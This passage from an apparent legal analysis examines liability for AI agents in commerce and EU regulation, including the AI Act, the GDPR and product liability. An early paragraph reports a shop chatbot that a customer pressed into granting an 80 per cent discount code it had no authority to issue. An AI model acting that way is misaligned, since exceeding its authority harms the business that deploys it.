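It is harder to say what the carrier "should have seen" if the carrier also uses an AI agent. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed them. The court held that the deals were binding. Since the programs could not know anything, the court looked at what the programmer had known or believed when writing them and up to the time of the deals. This approach works for a program that always responds the same way to the same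 input. A language model's developer may not know that the model will be used to bargain over a truck, so a court would have to consider someone else's knowledge, perhaps that of the person who deployed it.

An AI agent may also exceed its instructions. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a shop whose chatbot let a customer bargain it up to an 80 per cent discount, then issued a code it had no authority to issue. The checkout rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on a large order and wrote the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. If the chatbot had been a human salesperson, the question would be apparent authority. A business must honour an employee's promise if it led the customer to reasonably believe that the employee could make it. A customer might reasonably believe this of a 10 per cent discount, but hardly of an 80 per cent discount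 obtained by persistence, especially after the checkout rejected the code.

Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, so that a contract signed by a company's AI binds the company just as one signed by an employee would. This would help customers where a court might otherwise excuse the company. It could also help the company, because what a mere tool does is the company's own act, whereas the company can argue that an agent exceeded its authority and that the other side should have known. A broker can strengthen that argument by telling carriers in advance that any price above, say, $2,500 needs an employee's written confirmation.

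### Where EU law separates rules from AI

Whether a company uses a fixed threshold or a language model to accept an offer hardly matters in contract law, but it can determine whether the EU's AI Act of 2024 applies. The Act defines an AI system as one that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Its preamble excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A company that replaces such a rule with a language model may therefore bring its process under the Act for the first time.

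The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how to apply the test. Inference includes the way developers build the system, so a model that learned from data counts even if it stops learning once in use. The guidelines exclude simple averages, such as one used for a basic forecast of how many items a shop will sell each day. The reorder rule with its 180-day average is therefore outside the Act, but a neural network like Alibaba's DeepStock would be inside it if a European retailer used one.

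The guidelines also distinguish a recommendation, which a person evaluates, from a decision, which takes effect without human intervention. Google's cooling system went from making recommendations to making decisions between 2016 and 2018, but it would have counted as an AI system at both stages.

The boundary is less clear than these examples suggest. An early medical expert system counts as AI, although experts wrote all its rules, because the software combined the rules to reach conclusions. But the guidelines exclude a system that uses machine learning to predict traffic on a satellite network and allocate bandwidth, because they consider that it only speeds up an established kind of optimisation. A company could say much the same about an autoscaler that uses machine learning. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) says the examples lack an obvious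 logic. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* points out that logistic regression, a standard statistical method, is outside the definition when it helps with optimisation but inside it when it helps to decide who gets public benefits.

Google's scheduling rule for Borg is particularly hard to classify. It is short, fixed and readable, like one an engineer might write, but an AI system wrote it, so people did not "solely" define it. The guidelines treat deriving an algorithm from data as a form of inference, which suggests that the definition covers the rule, but they also exclude classical heuristics and some optimisation tools, which suggests that it does not. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

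### Which operational uses are high-risk

Who is legally responsible for an AI's decision matters little to most companies. According to the European Commission, the EU AI Act places no requirements on the vast majority of AI systems. Its heavy duties apply to high-risk systems. Two of the high-risk categories, critical infrastructure and the management of workers, matter for operations.

An infrastructure system is high-risk only if it is a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems add that the authorities must have designated the deployer as a "critical entity". The same software could thus be high-risk at one company and not at another. The drafts give these examples:

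| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud data centres | Controlling fire alarms | Predicting network load |
| Roads | Adjusting traffic lights | Analysing traffic without changing anything |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in critical functions such as load distribution | Forecasting demand |
| Water and gas | Measuring water pressure | Predicting pipeline maintenance while separate safety systems still work |

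An autoscaler or a stock-ordering system is clearly on the right-hand side. AI cooling is a closer case. Under an amendment in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of purposes such as performance optimisation or efficiency are not safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A system like Google's is probably not high-risk, because it exists to save energy, and a local controller and the old rules protect the building if it fails. If a data centre removed those safeguards to save money, its system might count as high-risk.

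Some of the drafts' distinctions are very fine. For example, the European Commission says that an AI system that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check lacks a direct safety function, but this system is hard to tell apart from the high-risk example in the table. The Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

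The high-risk list covers AI used to hire workers, to decide on promotion or dismissal, to monitor and evaluate performance, and "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits" (quoted in SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Compliance Guide*). Warehouse software that gives each job to the nearest worker would probably fall outside that last category, but software that learned who was fastest and gave them the heaviest jobs would fall within it. Luna, the shop agent that interviewed applicants and recommended a dismissal, would be high-risk if it did the same work in the EU. Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the drafts also cover freelancers and contractors, and that a US company allocating tasks to workers in the EU may have to comply.

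DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a system may be high-risk even if a manager formally makes the final decision, as long as the system's output heavily influences the result. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the draft guidelines' test is real authority rather than formal authority. The Act exempts systems that only do a narrow procedural task, prepare for a later assessment, improve finished human work or detect patterns in past decisions. But under the drafts, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a provider cannot get this exemption "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The exemption is also unavailable for any system that profiles people, which rules out most software for evaluating workers.

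A company also cannot avoid the high-risk category by dividing the work among several agents. Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* says the draft guidelines call for linked agents to be assessed together if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. For example, an agent that collects delivery times, one that ranks drivers and one that assigns shifts could count as a single high-risk system.

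### What deployers must do, and when

A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign its oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The deployer must also check that its input data is suitable, monitor the system, suspend it if it seems dangerous, report serious incidents and keep the system's logs for at least six months. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

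These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were late, and the resulting amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). With the two directives discussed below, the dates are now:

| Obligation | Date |
|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
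| Design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| New Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for infrastructure and worker management | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |

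The training duty covers every deployer of an AI system, including a shop that uses one only to order soap. It originally required companies to ensure that their employees had sufficient knowledge. Companies must now take measures to support that knowledge, but they need not guarantee that any employee reaches a given level.

Private companies have a reason to install high-risk systems early. The Act will not apply to a system in use before the Act's start date unless the system's design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that starts ranking its warehouse staff with AI in November 2027 could avoid duties that bind a competitor who starts a month later. The exemption may not last long for systems built on language models, because vendors replace the models often, but a company could argue that a new model inside the same product is not a significant design change.

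### Decisions about people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has limited employers' automated decisions about individuals since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, state their case and contest the result. The article applies whether or not a system counts as AI, so automatically rejecting every applicant below a certain income under a fixed rule is an automated decision, just as a rejection by a neural network is.

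In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it much harder for companies to argue that a score was only an input and that somebody else made the decision. In case C-634/21, the German credit agency SCHUFA had given a woman a poor score, and a bank had refused her a loan. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have had a gap, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could say it had not refused the loan.

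The same reasoning could apply to an AI system inside a company. Suppose software recommends 400 dismissals a year and a manager accepts 398 of them after spending about a minute on each. A court could well find that the software makes the decisions. That finding would be much harder to support if the manager rejected 60 and could explain accepting the rest. The court has not ruled on such a case, but a company should keep records of how often its reviewers disagree with the system and how long they take.

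Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, concerns what a company must explain about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn which personal data had been used and how, in a form an ordinary person could understand. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed with an income €200 higher. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

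Showing that a fact such as income changed a decision is easy with a threshold and harder with a language model. A company can change the income and run the model again, but the answer may also vary between identical runs, as it did in the Beer Game. The company would have to run each version many times to show that the difference was not due to chance. The reasons the model writes down may also not be the real ones.

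The Platform Work Directive goes further for companies that organise work through an app, such as food delivery and taxi services. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account or to end the contract. The platform must explain such decisions in writing and reply within two weeks to a worker who asks for a review. At least every two years, it must also assess how its automated systems affect workers. These rules protect the self-employed as well as employees. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In any country that missed the deadline, workers will generally have to rely on older rules against a private platform.

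None of these laws protects companies from one another. A haulage firm that a broker's AI ranks last has no rights under Article 22, because the article protects only human beings. A self-employed driver with a single truck may have those rights, if the ranking is automatic and the driver loses enough work because of it.

### When software causes damage

The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if nobody proves they were careless, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Under the previous law, from 1985, it was uncertain whether software counted as a product. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects they introduce through later updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. If an injured person would find it excessively difficult to prove how a complex system failed, they can ask the court to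 presume a defect by showing that one is likely.

The directive covers death, injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Only individuals can claim. It does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, or purely economic loss, such as lost profit that does not result from injury or damage. Most of the mistakes described in earlier sections would therefore fall outside it:

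| Mistake | Covered? |
|---|---|
| AI cooling fails and ruins a cloud company's servers | No, because they are business property |
| The same failure destroys a customer's family photos | Yes, if the loss has a monetary value |
| An ordering agent buys far too much stock | No, because the loss is purely economic |
| A chatbot gives wrong advice about a refund | No, for the same reason |
| Warehouse software steers a vehicle into a worker | Yes |

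In the cases marked "yes", the claimant must still establish a defect, with the help of a presumption if the court allows one. A deployer is not usually the manufacturer, but it can become one if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others or puts it into service. A company that retrains a vendor's model to drive its own forklifts should therefore check whether it has taken on the vendor's liability.

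The Commission also proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over carelessness with AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims for economic loss therefore still depend on national law and, between companies, mostly on their contracts.

### How contracts divide the loss

Typically, a deployer buys an agent from a software vendor, which builds it on another company's model. A customer who suffers a loss will usually claim against the deployer, as Moffatt did, because the customer dealt with that company. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the vendor, and the vendor from the model maker.

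Contracts between AI providers and their business customers usually limit how much the customer can recover. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms generally capped each side's liability at the fees the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. They also made the customer responsible for judging whether the model's output suited its purpose and where a person should review it. AWS's customer agreement had a similar cap at the time, based on payments for the service that caused the problem.

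Suppose a retailer pays a vendor $120,000 a year for an ordering agent, and the vendor pays a model maker $20,000 a year. The agent places orders that lose the retailer $1 million. If each contract caps liability at a year's fees, and both claims succeed in full, the loss divides like this:

| Company | Recovers | Bears |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $120,000 | $880,000 |
| Vendor | $20,000 | $100,000 |
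| Model maker | Nothing | $20,000 |

The retailer will often recover nothing, because it must first show that the vendor broke the contract. Few vendors promise that their agent will make good decisions, and an order that looks foolish afterwards may have been reasonable at the time. The vendor could also blame the retailer's settings, much as Amazon blamed its own outage on "user error".

A retailer with some bargaining power can ask for promises that are easier to check. A vendor may refuse to guarantee good orders but agree that separate software will block any order above $50,000, and accept a higher liability cap if that software fails. If an order for $400,000 goes through, the retailer can show that the software failed without arguing about the agent's judgement. The retailer still bears the loss from many small bad orders, which is reasonable because it sees its own sales figures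 and can stop the agent.

Records will matter in any such dispute. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* describes a US case in which a chief executive followed most of an AI tool's recommendations for preventing a subsidiary from reaching its sales targets. The court quoted the executive's chats with the tool at length. A deployer's logs could likewise show that its staff overruled a sound recommendation, or knew for weeks that the agent was ordering too much.

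Contracts can also shift duties under the AI Act. A deployer that puts an ordinary AI system to a high-risk use takes on the legal duties of a provider, which are much heavier than a deployer's. The original provider must normally supply documents, technical access and information about known faults, unless it has clearly specified that the system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. If a retailer's ordering agent came with such a clause and the retailer used the agent to rank warehouse staff, the retailer would have to prove that the system met the Act's requirements without any right to the vendor's documentation.
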